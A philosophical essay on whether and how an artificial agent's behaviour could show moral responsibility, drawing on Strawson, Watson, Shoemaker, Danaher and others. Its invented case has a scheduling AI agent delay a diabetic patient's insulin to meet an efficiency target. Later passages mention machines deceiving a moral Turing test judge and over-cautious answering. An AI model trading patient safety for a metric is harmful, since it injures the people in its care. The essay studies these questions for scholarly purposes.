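# What behaviour would show that an artificial agent can take moral responsibility

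## What it means to take moral responsibility

Philosophers usually use "moral responsibility" to mean being open to moral praise or blame for what one does. Most adults are open to it for most of their conduct, but a storm that sinks a ship is not, and neither is a two-year-old who sets fire to the curtains. Artificial agents, meaning computer systems that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step, now do work in which a mistake can injure someone. For about twenty years philosophers have asked whether such a system could be morally responsible too, which raises the practical question of what conduct, over months or years, would show that it was. However, "responsible" has several meanings, and an agent may be responsible in one sense but fall far short in another.

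In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson quotes in full in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board, because that is a captain's job. He drank every night and lost the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and a court found him criminally responsible. He always insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a position. Causal responsibility is having brought something about, which storms can do as well as captains. Capacity responsibility is having the mental abilities that blame presupposes, and liability responsibility is having to pay, explain or face punishment when harm occurs.

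A person can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but it doesn't follow that anyone may blame him. Being morally responsible for a harm also differs from having a duty because of one's role. A ship's captain has a duty to his passengers even on a voyage where nothing goes wrong.

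Being held responsible is also different from being responsible. Roughly, a person is morally responsible for his conduct if he has certain powers and capacities and the conduct came from his using them. Other people hold him responsible by blaming him, praising him or demanding an apology, and they can do this to the wrong person. People also hold machines responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 200 people, using short stories about bail decisions adapted from real cases in Florida. A human or an AI program advised on bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants blamed the program about as much as the human and expected both to justify themselves, but they were less inclined to think the program had the duty or the authority to get the job right.

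That is decent evidence about whom people blame. Whether it is also evidence about whether the program is responsible depends on a dispute that Oimann and Tollon trace to the 1960s in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. Some philosophers think our practices of blame settle who is responsible, while others think those practices at best track a fact that would hold without them.

Taking responsibility is something a person does, and someone can be responsible without doing it. People use the phrase about the future, when they accept a task, and about the past, when they own up to a fault. *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson that shaped much later work on the subject, describes what owning up involves. To ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one's action showed an attitude others could properly resent, and partly to renounce that attitude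 from then on. Saying the words is not enough. A minister who "takes full responsibility" for a department's error may have had no part in it, and a father who apologises for his toddler is not confessing to anything. So to take moral responsibility for its own act, an agent has to be open to blame for the act, acknowledge the fault as its own, and give up whatever led to it.

### Control and knowledge

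Philosophers usually name two conditions for being morally responsible for a particular act: control over it and knowledge of it. Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), illustrates them with a guest who knocks over a valuable vase in your hall. If a child ran into him and sent him stumbling, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind the door he was opening, he did not know it was there, and nobody could have expected him to. In both cases he helped cause the breakage but is not to blame. If he was careless, he is to blame even though he did not mean to break anything.

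Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, spell out both conditions, control and knowledge, with artificial systems in mind. On the account of control they adopt, a person controls an act if she could recognise the reasons for and against it and act on them, a capacity called reasons-responsiveness. She need not deliberate, so someone who sees a child drowning and jumps in without a thought still controls the jump. Knowledge means awareness of what one is doing, of whether it is right or wrong, of the consequences a reasonable person would foresee and, where the act is wrong, of at least one acceptable alternative. This awareness can stay in the background, as a driver's awareness of the traffic does on a familiar road; otherwise no absent-minded driver would be to blame for an accident. But the person must be aware of the act under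 the right description. A man who knows that he is bending his finger but not that he is pulling a trigger does not fire the gun intentionally.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that neither condition, as philosophers usually state it, rules out artificial systems in principle. They think the difficulty lies in a narrower requirement, that the agent be aware of itself as the one acting. Many philosophers think a system without consciousness cannot meet this requirement.

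### Reactive attitudes, and who is exempt from them

Control and knowledge concern one act at a time. A more general question is whether the agent is of a kind that one can sensibly blame at all. Strawson approached this question by looking at how people actually respond to one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt arouses a resentment that the accident does not. Strawson's term "reactive attitudes" covers responses such as resentment, gratitude, indignation on another person's behalf and guilt over one's own conduct. These attitudes respond to the good will, ill will or indifference in what people do (the quality of their will), and they rest on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of regard.

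Two kinds of plea can deflect resentment, which the philosopher Gary Watson calls excuses and exemptions. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are excuses. Someone who accepts an excuse still sees the person as a fit target for resentment in general, and concludes only that he showed no ill will this time. "He's only a child" is an exemption, and someone who accepts it stops demanding goodwill from him. People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards an exempt agent, thinking about how to manage, treat, train or avoid him. They may pity, love or talk to him, but they cannot really quarrel with him or reason with him.

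A toddler who bites his sister is exempt from moral responsibility because he cannot yet understand the demand behind resentment or feel guilty for ignoring it. Most philosophers think that non-human animals also lack these capacities, so the sensible response to a dog that bites is a muzzle or training. Strawson describes how children gradually outgrow their exemption, as their parents manage them less and respond to them more with real moral reactions. This is the nearest precedent for judging an artificial agent by a long record of dealings with it. The large difference is that we know children usually become responsible adults, but we have no such knowledge about how artificial agents will develop.

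People may be able to wrong a being that nobody can blame. Anyone who hurts a toddler, for example, wrongs him, and others will be indignant on his behalf. Philosophers often call a being to whom others owe moral concern a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, so moral demands fall on it. Most adults are both, while toddlers are only patients. Whether people could wrong an artificial agent is therefore a separate question from whether they could rightly blame it.

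### Three senses of responsibility

Even when no one exempts someone from responsibility, calling them responsible can mean three different things. Suppose a friend was going to drive you to an early train and doesn't come.

Suppose a man forgets something, as he tends to forget whatever matters only to other people. He had no reason for forgetting, so there seems little point in asking him to justify it, but the lapse still reveals a fault in him. This is responsibility as *attributability*, which means that the act shows something morally relevant about the agent.

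Perhaps instead he had only said that he might come, and in the morning he decided that you could just as well take the bus. He acted on a judgement, so you can properly ask for his reasons. This is *answerability*. You can tell him that his reasons are poor, and you may not count on him again, but you have no real grievance because he promised nothing.

Suppose someone promised you a lift, knew that you had no other way of getting there, and stayed in bed. You can resent that, tell him so and expect him to make it up to you. He is responsible in the sense of *accountability*, which means that he is a proper target of blame, sanctions or demands for amends. The broken promise also reflects on his character and his judgement, so all three senses of responsibility apply.

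Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in 1996. In his view, an act is attributable to someone when it comes from that person's own values. Accountability also involves demands and the prospect of adverse treatment, so it raises the question of fairness. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, sums up Watson's test as whether sanctions are fairly applied. A man whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others may do cruel things that are attributable to him, but it would be unfair to blame him fully.

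*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) argued that answerability is distinct from both attributability and accountability. *Responsibility From the Margins* (Shoemaker, 2015) gave each of these three senses of responsibility its own set of required capacities. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, assessments of attributability concern an agent's character, those of answerability concern judgement, and those of accountability concern regard for others. Shoemaker's evidence is the ambivalence people feel about agents with dementia, depression or psychopathy, who seem responsible in some ways and not in others.

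*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) denies that there are three senses of responsibility. Smith thinks that being responsible for something just is being open to demands to justify it. She would probably say that even the forgetful friend is answerable, because what a person fails to notice generally reflects what he takes to matter. She also challenges Shoemaker's example of George, who gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary. Martha is privately disappointed, which Shoemaker reads as holding George answerable but not accountable. Smith asks us to imagine that one year Martha loses her temper and tells him. George is the same man doing the same thing, so it is hard to see how her outburst could have changed the kind of responsibility he bears.

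This is a good argument against drawing the line by how the injured party reacts. It is weaker against drawing the line by capacities, since George has all of them. An artificial agent might lack some. It could conceivably explain its reasoning and revise it under criticism, yet still not be something we could fairly blame. In that case it is safer to keep the three questions separate. Little is lost if Smith is right, because an agent that fails on answerability would then fail altogether.

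### Why people ask this about machines

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias pointed out that some machines change their own rules as they learn, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist, and that will sometimes diagnose it in healthy people. He argued that for a growing class of such harms, nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed, and he called this the responsibility gap.

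Oimann and Tollon sort the replies into three groups. Some hold that a human does meet the ordinary conditions, others that these harms are accidents and the wish to blame somebody is misguided, and others that philosophers should adapt the conditions. A few writers would assign some of the responsibility to the machine itself. That helps only if the machine really is responsible, because otherwise it gives the people behind the machine a way to avoid responsibility.

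### An invented case

In this invented case, a company sends nurses to patients' homes and uses an AI agent to plan their rounds. The agent runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. It can move a visit without asking anyone, and it writes to nurses and families. The company has set it an efficiency target of less driving time per visit. One patient has diabetes and cannot inject his own insulin, and his record carries a warning that the morning dose must not be late. The agent opens the record, moves the visit from eight in the morning to three in the afternoon, and meets the day's target. The nurse arrives to find the patient confused and very ill, and he ends up in hospital. His daughter writes to the agent to ask why the visit was moved.

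The agent helped cause the harm, and its job was to plan safe rounds, but neither fact makes it morally responsible. The people who chose the target and let the agent act unsupervised may well be to blame, whether or not the agent is.

Control, in this case, would require that the warning could have changed what the agent did. Knowledge would require that the agent knew it was delaying a sick man's insulin, not just moving an entry in a timetable. The opened record shows only that the agent had access to the warning, which is not enough to establish either condition.

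The act is *attributable* to the agent only if it reveals something about the agent itself, such as a settled willingness to compromise patients' safety to save time. It would not reveal this if the agent had misread a date. If the company had told the agent to put the target above everything else, the act might reveal more about the company than about the agent.

The agent would be *answerable* only if it had moved the visit for reasons it took to justify the move, and could give those reasons and take in an objection. Smith observes that "Why are you so short?" can ask for an explanation but not for a justification. We can ask any machine "why" in the explanatory sense, and a log entry recording 22 minutes saved would answer the question. But the daughter wants a justification, and the log entry doesn't tell her whether the saving was supposed to be worth the risk to her father.

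She is asking for an explanation, which does not yet amount to blame. Duff imagines a driver who has run into your parked car. You expect him to explain himself before you condemn him, and it matters whether he swerved to avoid a small boy or a snail. Saving another patient who would have died without a nurse at eight would have been a good reason to move the visit, like avoiding the boy, but the 22 minutes are as weak a reason as the snail.

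*Accountability* would require the most of the agent. It must be able to understand the demand that it show regard for the patient, it must have been able to meet that demand, and blaming it must be fair. It must also be capable of admitting the fault and renouncing the attitude behind it, which Strawson takes a request for forgiveness to involve. The company can retrain the agent, restrict it or switch it off without holding it accountable, just as an engineer can repair or shut down a faulty lift. The agent could send the daughter a well-worded apology within seconds whether or not it met any of these requirements.

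## Why judge by behaviour, and what behaviour is meant to prove

The daughter cannot look inside the agent to find out whether its apology means anything, but she could not have looked inside a human planner who moved the visit and wrote to say how sorry he was. She would have judged him by his letter, what his colleagues told her about him, and how he planned the next month's rounds. People ascribe responsibility to one another on this kind of evidence every day, and they are usually right to. Under a behavioural criterion, we would judge artificial agents in the same way, by their observable conduct and speech alone.

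### The argument from other minds

The case for judging by behaviour starts from the problem of other minds, the difficulty of justifying one's belief that anybody else has a mind. Nobody directly observes another person's intentions, knowledge or remorse, yet we justifiably ascribe responsibility to other adults based on what they do and say. Since we ought to treat like cases alike, we should also ascribe responsibility to an artificial agent that behaves as responsible adults do, unless we can point to a difference that matters.

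Coeckelbergh (2009) observes in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that even a murder court judges whether the accused was responsible by how he appears. It reconstructs the crime and his history with the victim, but does not look for his free will. Brain scans also depend on behavioural evidence. Danaher points out in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* that neuroscientists learn which pattern of brain activity goes with pleasure by asking the person in the scanner what he feels.

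Danaher bases a principle on the demand to treat like cases alike. If one being shows roughly the same patterns of behaviour as another, and we ascribe rights and duties to the other because of those patterns, we must either ascribe the same rights and duties to both or stop relying on those patterns. He thinks switching to other patterns of behaviour would not help, because some machine might show those too.

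### Where the comparison with other people weakens

We judge other people by more than their behaviour. When a colleague blushes and apologises, you know what shame is like, that she has the same sort of brain and body as you, and that her parents told her off as a child. Your belief that she is ashamed rests partly on these shared causes. If an artificial agent apologised, you would have the apology but not the shared causes.

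Danaher replies to the appeal to biology with an example. If you learned that your spouse of twenty years was a silicon-based alien from the Andromeda galaxy, it would be cruel to conclude that you no longer owed your spouse anything. The example makes it hard to believe that only creatures made of the right material can matter morally or be responsible. It does less to show that shared biology is worthless as evidence, because nobody built the alien to seem like a loving spouse.

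The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, whom Danaher quotes, argues that as long as we can explain a robot's behaviour by the fact that someone designed it to behave that way, we have no good reason to think that the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher answers that parents may one day design their babies, and that nobody would deny those babies moral status. He is right that having a designer does not rule out moral status. But we would not explain a designed baby's crying by saying that an engineer wanted it to look sad. A large language model can write a good apology because its training text contains many apologies, and it could do so whether or not it was capable of regret.

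*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that Danaher's theory is strongest as an inference to the best explanation, in which we ascribe a property to a being because the property best explains the being's behaviour. If so, an agent's history matters even though its materials may not, because its history affects which explanation is best.

Machines are shaped by others, but so are people, and if that ruled out responsibility, nobody would be responsible. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, a review of the debate about moral agency in machines, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) report that the philosopher Thomas Powers likens a child's genes to its hardware and software, and the lessons of its upbringing to instructions from outside. However, children and machines may learn the same rules in different ways. According to Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*,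 human beings come to comply with moral norms because they are sensitive to blame and praise, while a machine can comply without any such sensitivity. So when an adult reliably keeps promises, we can infer more about what lies behind the conduct than we can when a machine does the same.

### Three claims about behaviour

Suppose the nursing company keeps its agent in service, and for two years the agent's record is excellent. It never delays another dose. It turns down savings that would put a patient at risk, and tells families about its mistakes before they notice them. Three directors agree that this record settles whether the agent is responsible, but they mean different things.

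One director thinks the agent probably has the capacities that responsibility requires, because its record would be hard to explain otherwise. This is the *evidential* claim, that behaviour is evidence of inner capacities. Her colleague thinks that behaving this way is all that responsibility consists in, so the record isn't evidence of anything further. This is the *constitutive* claim. The chairman thinks such a record is enough for people to treat the agent as responsible, whatever the agent is. This is the *practical* claim.

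Suppose an engineer discovers that a separate safety filter has been blocking dangerous changes all along, and that the agent's own plans are as careless as ever. The director, who took the agent's behaviour as evidence, has to withdraw her conclusion. Her colleague has to decide whether the filter is part of the agent, because if it is, the agent has behaved just as he thought. The chairman may see no reason to change anything, as long as the visits are safe and the families get their answers.

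Each claim therefore needs its own kind of support. Supporting the evidential claim requires reasons to think that an agent without the capacities would probably not have behaved this way, which means ruling out other explanations for the behaviour. This support always comes in degrees, and new evidence can overturn the claim.

No record of behaviour, however long, could establish the constitutive claim. It needs a philosophical argument that two agents who would behave alike in every situation could not differ in responsibility, even if one were a conscious human being and the other had no consciousness. It also needs a way to know how the agent would behave in situations that have never arisen. The claim rules out a perfect imitator, because an agent that never failed to show the signs of responsibility would be responsible.

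The practical claim needs evidence about what happens when people treat the agent as responsible, including whether blame improves its conduct, whether injured people get what they are owed, and whether the humans behind the agent become more or less careful. The claim also needs a reason to think the treatment is fair, whatever good it does.

The argument from other minds does not support all three equally, because it concerns what we can know. A doctor may know about a headache only from the patient's complaint, but the headache is still something different from the complaint. Behdadi and Munthe make a similar point using a proposal by Linda Johansson. She suggests that we keep the view that a moral agent must have beliefs and desires, and treat any agent that shows the usual signs of them as if it had them. If that is good enough in practice, our ignorance of other minds gives us no reason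 to redefine moral agency as behaviour.

### Responsibility as a kind of conduct

Some philosophers nevertheless define moral agency by what an agent does. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three conditions. An agent is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, *autonomous* if it can change its state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes. The nursing company's agent would meet all three if it rearranged the day when a nurse called in sick, improved next week's rounds overnight with no prompt, and learned from late arrivals to allow more time for traffic.

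Whether a system meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features someone uses to describe it. Good and evil also depend on observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that no patient gets his insulin more than an hour late, the company's agent is evil, regardless of what it intended.

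These conditions admit very simple programs. An email filter that sorts incoming messages, clears out old ones overnight and adjusts its rules to what the user deletes would count as an agent, and it could become evil by deleting one letter from a hospital. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence, but reply that moral agency and responsibility are separate. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, they say that we do not blame artificial agents, because these have no psychology, though we can rightly regard them as sources of evil. The reply is consistent, but it means that their constitutive claim is about something less than moral responsibility, since an agent could meet all their conditions and still not be open to blame.

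Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, object to letting people choose the level at which they describe a program. A program may look like a moral agent to its users while its designer can see that an unchangeable table controls everything it does. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for it. Floridi and Sanders had pointed out that a lot of software has no such designer, because teams assemble it from purchased parts, automated tools write some of it, and other people maintain it for years. A large language model complicates both positions, because no designer wrote the numbers that govern its replies, but those numbers usually stay fixed while the model is in use.

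Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders. He agrees that independence from direct control is not enough, since bacteria and computer viruses have it, and he adds two requirements. A robot's behaviour must be so complex that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, and we must be unable to make sense of the behaviour without assuming that the robot has a responsibility to someone. His example is a robot nurse whose conduct we can explain only by saying that it believes it has a duty to care for its patients. The belief may be merely apparent, and the robot need not be conscious, so his view is constitutive too. Sullins thought that nobody could yet build such a nurse and that a less able machine would not be a full moral agent, but he held that even the modest robots of the time could be seen as moral agents of a sort at some levels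 of abstraction.

Sullins considers the objection that a programmed machine never really chooses. AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord illustrates it with PERI, a laboratory robot that either holds on to a globe, which represents doing right, or drops it. The program determines which it does, and adding a random element would only replace the programmer's decision with chance. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry determine what people want and believe, so by the same reasoning people are not moral agents either.

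This answers Bringsjord, but Sullins has a more awkward problem, because the explanation we are forced to give depends on how much we know. The patient's daughter may be able to describe the company's agent only as caring, or not caring, about her father, while an engineer with the logs may quickly find another description. Sullins partly allows for this by reserving the term "robust" moral agent for robots that appear autonomous from many points of view, and the engineer's ought to be one of them.

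Gogoshin reaches a constitutive claim by another route, arguing that our practices of praise and blame pick out the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms. We rarely ask people why they did the right thing, so a man who helps a stranger only to impress the bystanders is still praised. When we do ask wrongdoers for their reasons, they tend to make up good ones afterwards. Blame teaches people mainly that certain acts have unpleasant consequences. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house so he can watch the end of a match, his friend's resentment gives him a reason not to do it again, but the resentment is not what made breaking the promise wrong. A robot that reliably kept the moral rules of its surroundings would therefore meet the standard people apply to one another. Gogoshin does not think it would have moral autonomy, which means acting for the moral reason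 itself, but argues that we don't require it of people in practice either.

Such a robot could not feel guilt, and nobody could really forgive it, so blaming it might leave the injured person with nothing. Gogoshin replies that an agent can be responsible without being a suitable target for active blame. Besides, some people cannot give any satisfaction to those they have wronged, perhaps because of addiction or mental illness. Society needs other ways of answering for the harm they do, and these could cover robots too. But Gogoshin concedes a good deal here, because a robot that nobody can fittingly blame is not accountable, and accountability is the sense of responsibility that matters most to the daughter.

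The argument from our practices also has a gap, because we may be looking for more than behaviour even though behaviour is all we can see. The friend left alone with the boxes resents the man once he learns about the match. He would not have resented him if he had learned that the man was at the hospital with a sick child, although the man failed to turn up in both cases. People often get motives wrong, as Gogoshin says, but they excuse and blame one another according to what they think the motives were. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to comply, which has the strange consequence that the most persistent swindlers would not be responsible.

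### Treating an agent as responsible

Coeckelbergh prefers to remain agnostic about what goes on inside an artificial agent. He introduces the term "virtual responsibility" for the responsibility that people ascribe to others based on how they appear. He argues that if a robot appeared to be conscious, rational and free, as people do, we should ascribe responsibility to it whether or not it really was any of those things. He did not think any robot in 2009 gave this impression. Until one does, he argues, we should blame the users and designers.

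Coeckelbergh argues that virtual responsibility calls only for virtual blame and punishment, for which the appearance of suffering is enough. This is his reply to the worry that it is pointless to punish something that cannot suffer. He is not enthusiastic about the idea, and suspects that such punishments would make society less humane. They would also be an inadequate response to the daughter, because her father's injury was real.

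Coeckelbergh answers the objection that a convincing enough appearance could make anything responsible by arguing that we can judge appearances well or badly, as courts do when they reconstruct a crime. But courts examine appearances carefully because they want to know what the accused actually intended, so his best example supports the evidential claim better than his own claim. He also compares social life to the theatre, where we do not ask whether an actor really has his character's desires. But audiences do not treat the actor playing Macbeth as a murderer, because they know something about him that his performance does not show.

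Behdadi and Munthe would ask how far we should include machines in the practices in which we normally assume that everyone is responsible, rather than what makes something a moral agent. They find that people in the debate use the term "moral agent" in so many ways that they often aren't disagreeing about the same thing. The answer to the new question would depend on the value of the machine's task, the harm it might do, and the wider effects of sharing responsibility with it. The nursing company could start now by deciding, for instance, whether the agent may reply to complaints on its own and which changes to a visit need a human planner to share responsibility for them.

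They acknowledge that if social benefit were enough to justify holding someone responsible, we might have to hold infants responsible whenever it was useful. They also describe a "demarcation problem": a criterion strict enough to keep machines out may exclude some people who belong in the practice, while one loose enough to include those people may let in machines that don't belong. They reply that rationality, understanding and the rest can still count as ethical considerations about whom to include. That is reasonable, but deciding whether to include a particular machine then requires evidence about whether it has these capacities.

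### Behaviour as evidence

Danaher's ethical behaviourism is the clearest statement of the evidential claim. He argues that a being's behaviour gives us sufficient grounds for believing that it has whatever matters morally. He does not reduce pain to pain behaviour, and he allows that consciousness may be the real reason we have duties to people and animals. He calls his view an ethical equivalent of the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Other philosophers have proposed versions of that test for moral judgement.

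Manufacturers could build robots to show the right signs. Danaher replies that we expose fakes by looking at more behaviour. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg and you see him sprinting down the street the next day, you have good reason to think he was lying. You have no such reason if he limps everywhere and complains to everyone. This test works on people because they get tired or careless when they have to keep up an act, but a machine designed to limp need never do so. *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021) therefore prefers to look beyond behaviour, and asks whether a system shares cognitive mechanisms with beings, such as animals, that we already think we can wrong. Danaher can accept some of this evidence because he counts the observable workings of the brain as behaviour, but a criterion limited to conduct and speech excludes it.

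Danaher writes about moral status, meaning what people owe to robots. Although his principle mentions duties as well as rights, it is not obvious that the theory carries over to what robots can be blamed for. One reason for doubt is that the consequences of mistakes seem to differ. Danaher notes that uncertainty about moral status is usually thought to favour inclusion, because it is worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that does not. Behdadi and Munthe extend this precaution to moral agency. But while misplaced concern wastes some kindness on a machine, misplaced blame lets the company point to its agent when the daughter asks who is at fault.

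In another respect the theory fits responsibility better than it fits moral status. Reasons-responsiveness, which control over an act requires, is partly a capacity to behave in certain ways, whereas a creature can be in pain without showing it and a machine can show the signs of pain and feel nothing. Behdadi and Munthe argue that abilities such as forming goals and weighing facts are dispositions, and do not seem to require consciousness. Other people can test for these abilities by changing the reasons and watching how the agent responds. Suppose the company's agent keeps an early visit when the patient's record carries a warning about insulin, moves it when there is no warning, and does the same with dangers that nobody told it to look for. It would then be hard to deny that the warnings affect its decisions as reasons do. It would be easier to doubt that the agent treats them as moral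 reasons, because it might be avoiding late doses with no idea that harming the patient would be wrong.

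## Testing whether the agent has moral concepts

Moral concepts are the concepts people use in moral judgement, such as wrong, promise, harm and fair. An agent that avoided late doses with no idea that harming a patient is wrong would lack a moral concept. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that toddlers are not moral agents, even though they act on purpose, because they lack moral concepts. It makes sense to test for these concepts before testing whether the agent acts on them.

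### What correct use has to cover

Semler holds that having a concept is roughly being able to use it appropriately and accurately. Someone who has the concept of a promise can tell a promise from a prediction, and knows that breaking one calls for an excuse. This view suits a behavioural criterion, because abilities show in what an agent says and does. The view can still be demanding, since Semler grants that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately but doesn't think simple accuracy is enough.

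An agent that has the concept of wrongness, and not just a rule against delaying insulin, should also object to leaving a bedridden patient without water all day, even though no warning in the patient's record mentions water.

The agent should also be able to recombine its concepts freely. The philosopher Gareth Evans called this the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Suppose the nursing company's agent can think that a nurse wronged a patient and that it moved a visit. Then it should be able to think that it wronged a patient. If it could not, it would be using "wronged" only as part of a stock phrase about nurses.

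Having a moral concept also requires understanding what follows when it applies. If the company promised to phone the daughter before any change to her father's visits, it owed her the call unless she released it from the promise. An agent that writes "we promised" in its letters but sees no difference between breaking a promise and changing a plan does not have the concept of a promise.

Finally, Semler thinks that anyone with moral concepts can tell moral norms from conventional ones. The company's nurses must wear a blue tunic, and they must not leave a diabetic patient without his insulin. If the company dropped both rules from its handbook, wearing a green tunic would be fine, but leaving the patient without insulin would be as wrong as before.

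### Knowing why something is wrong

An agent could sort acts into right and wrong without understanding why they belong there. Semler imagines someone who follows a moral rulebook, gives each reason its listed weight, and understands none of it. To say what understanding adds, she uses six abilities described by the philosopher Alison Hills. Applied to the question of why it was wrong to move the diabetic patient's visit, they are:

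1. *Following someone else's explanation.* The daughter explains that her father could not inject himself and that the delay put his life in danger. The agent sees that her point would not hold if a neighbour had given the injection at eight.
2. *Explaining it in one's own words.* The agent explains the mistake to a new nurse without repeating the daughter's phrases.
3. *Reaching the conclusion from the reasons.* Told only that the patient cannot inject himself, that his dose must not be late and that a later visit would save 22 minutes of driving, the agent concludes that moving the visit would be wrong.
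4. *Reaching a conclusion in a similar case.* Told that a woman relies on a nurse to change her oxygen cylinder before it runs out, the agent concludes that it would be wrong to put her off until the evening.
5. *Finding the reasons for the conclusion.* Told only that moving the insulin visit was wrong, the agent reads the patient's record and picks out the insulin, not the fact that he dislikes afternoon visits.
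6. *Finding the reasons in a similar case.* Told that it was wrong to put off the woman with the cylinder, the agent works out that she might have run out of oxygen.

A good explanation of the insulin case proves little, for the same reason a good apology proves little. The oxygen case is better evidence, especially if the tester makes up the details herself.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Semler discusses, objects that Hills and others with similar accounts confuse understanding something with being able to put it into words. A nurse with thirty years' experience may know at once that a visit must not be rescheduled but be unable to say why. A person's failure to explain is therefore weak evidence that they lack understanding. With a language model, the more likely mistake is to take a fluent explanation for understanding.

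### The moral/conventional task

Developmental psychologists, among them Elliot Turiel, devised a test of whether children can tell moral rules from conventions. The experimenter describes some misdeeds, such as pulling another child's hair or talking in class, and asks whether each was wrong and how serious it was. She then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it, and perhaps whether it would be all right in another school. A child who says that pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says is treating the rule against it as moral, while a child who says that talking is fine once the teacher permits it is treating that rule as a convention. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that children as young as three reliably put some misdeeds in each class. The question about permission matters most, because a child could learn by rote that adults forbid both.

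Psychologists later gave the task to people with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness and a lack of remorse. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders and found that the psychopathic group failed to draw the distinction. They tended to say that every misdeed would be unacceptable even with permission, so they were stricter about conventions than most people are. A popular explanation is that people who do not feel for victims cannot see how hitting differs from talking in class. But Blair also considered that offenders hoping for release might have wanted to show that they respected rules.

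In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl published a version of the test in which anyone who called every act morally wrong would get half the answers wrong. They told 109 imprisoned offenders, who varied in how psychopathic they were, that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong, and asked them to say which. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though IQ and some of the traits that make up psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

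Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2021) later found similar results in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, which pooled 23 samples with 4,376 people in all. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 on tasks about moral decisions and 0.10 on tasks about moral reasoning. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. Most psychopathic people probably have moral concepts, although philosophers still dispute whether they are moral agents.

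Blair's result points to a problem with giving the task to a machine. Developers often train AI agents to be cautious, and a cautious agent might say that a green tunic would be wrong even if the company allowed it, only because strict answers are rarely penalised. The 2012 design would expose this because it fixes how many acts belong to each kind.

Language models can at least name the kind of norm at stake. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 fairly small models on 227 pairs of short phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. The phrases in each pair differed by a moral standard, by another standard such as good manners, prudence or sound evidence, or only in how good a thing or situation was. When the researchers asked which standard applied to a phrase, each model favoured the human annotators' choice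 81 to 92% of the time.

They also looked inside the models, which goes beyond what a behavioural criterion allows. The same internal components produced the verdicts on a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. When the researchers disabled these components, the models' preference for the better phrase fell by a fifth to a quarter, and the drop was as large for other norms as for moral ones. This may not be a defect, since some psychologists think that human moral judgement is also just one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct. A bigger limitation is that naming the norm is easier than Turiel's task. A model might classify late insulin as a moral matter and still answer that the company's permission would make it all right.

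### Moral Turing tests

Another approach leaves the verdict to a human judge, as the Turing test does. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version in 2000, in which the judge and the machine talk only about morality. One attraction was that the people running it would not have to agree on a moral theory beforehand.

Allen and his colleagues saw that a machine might fail the test because it gave better answers than people do. They therefore described a comparative version, in which the judge reads about the actions of a person and a machine, without knowing which is which, and says which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if the judge does not pick it more often than the person. They also saw that this version may be too easy to pass, because people often behave badly.

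In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that imitation is the wrong thing to test. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning, or by doing no better than a person when it was capable of much more. They wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and check before use. That is good advice for a system made of written rules, but it is much harder to follow with a large language model, because its developers do not write out its reasoning steps.

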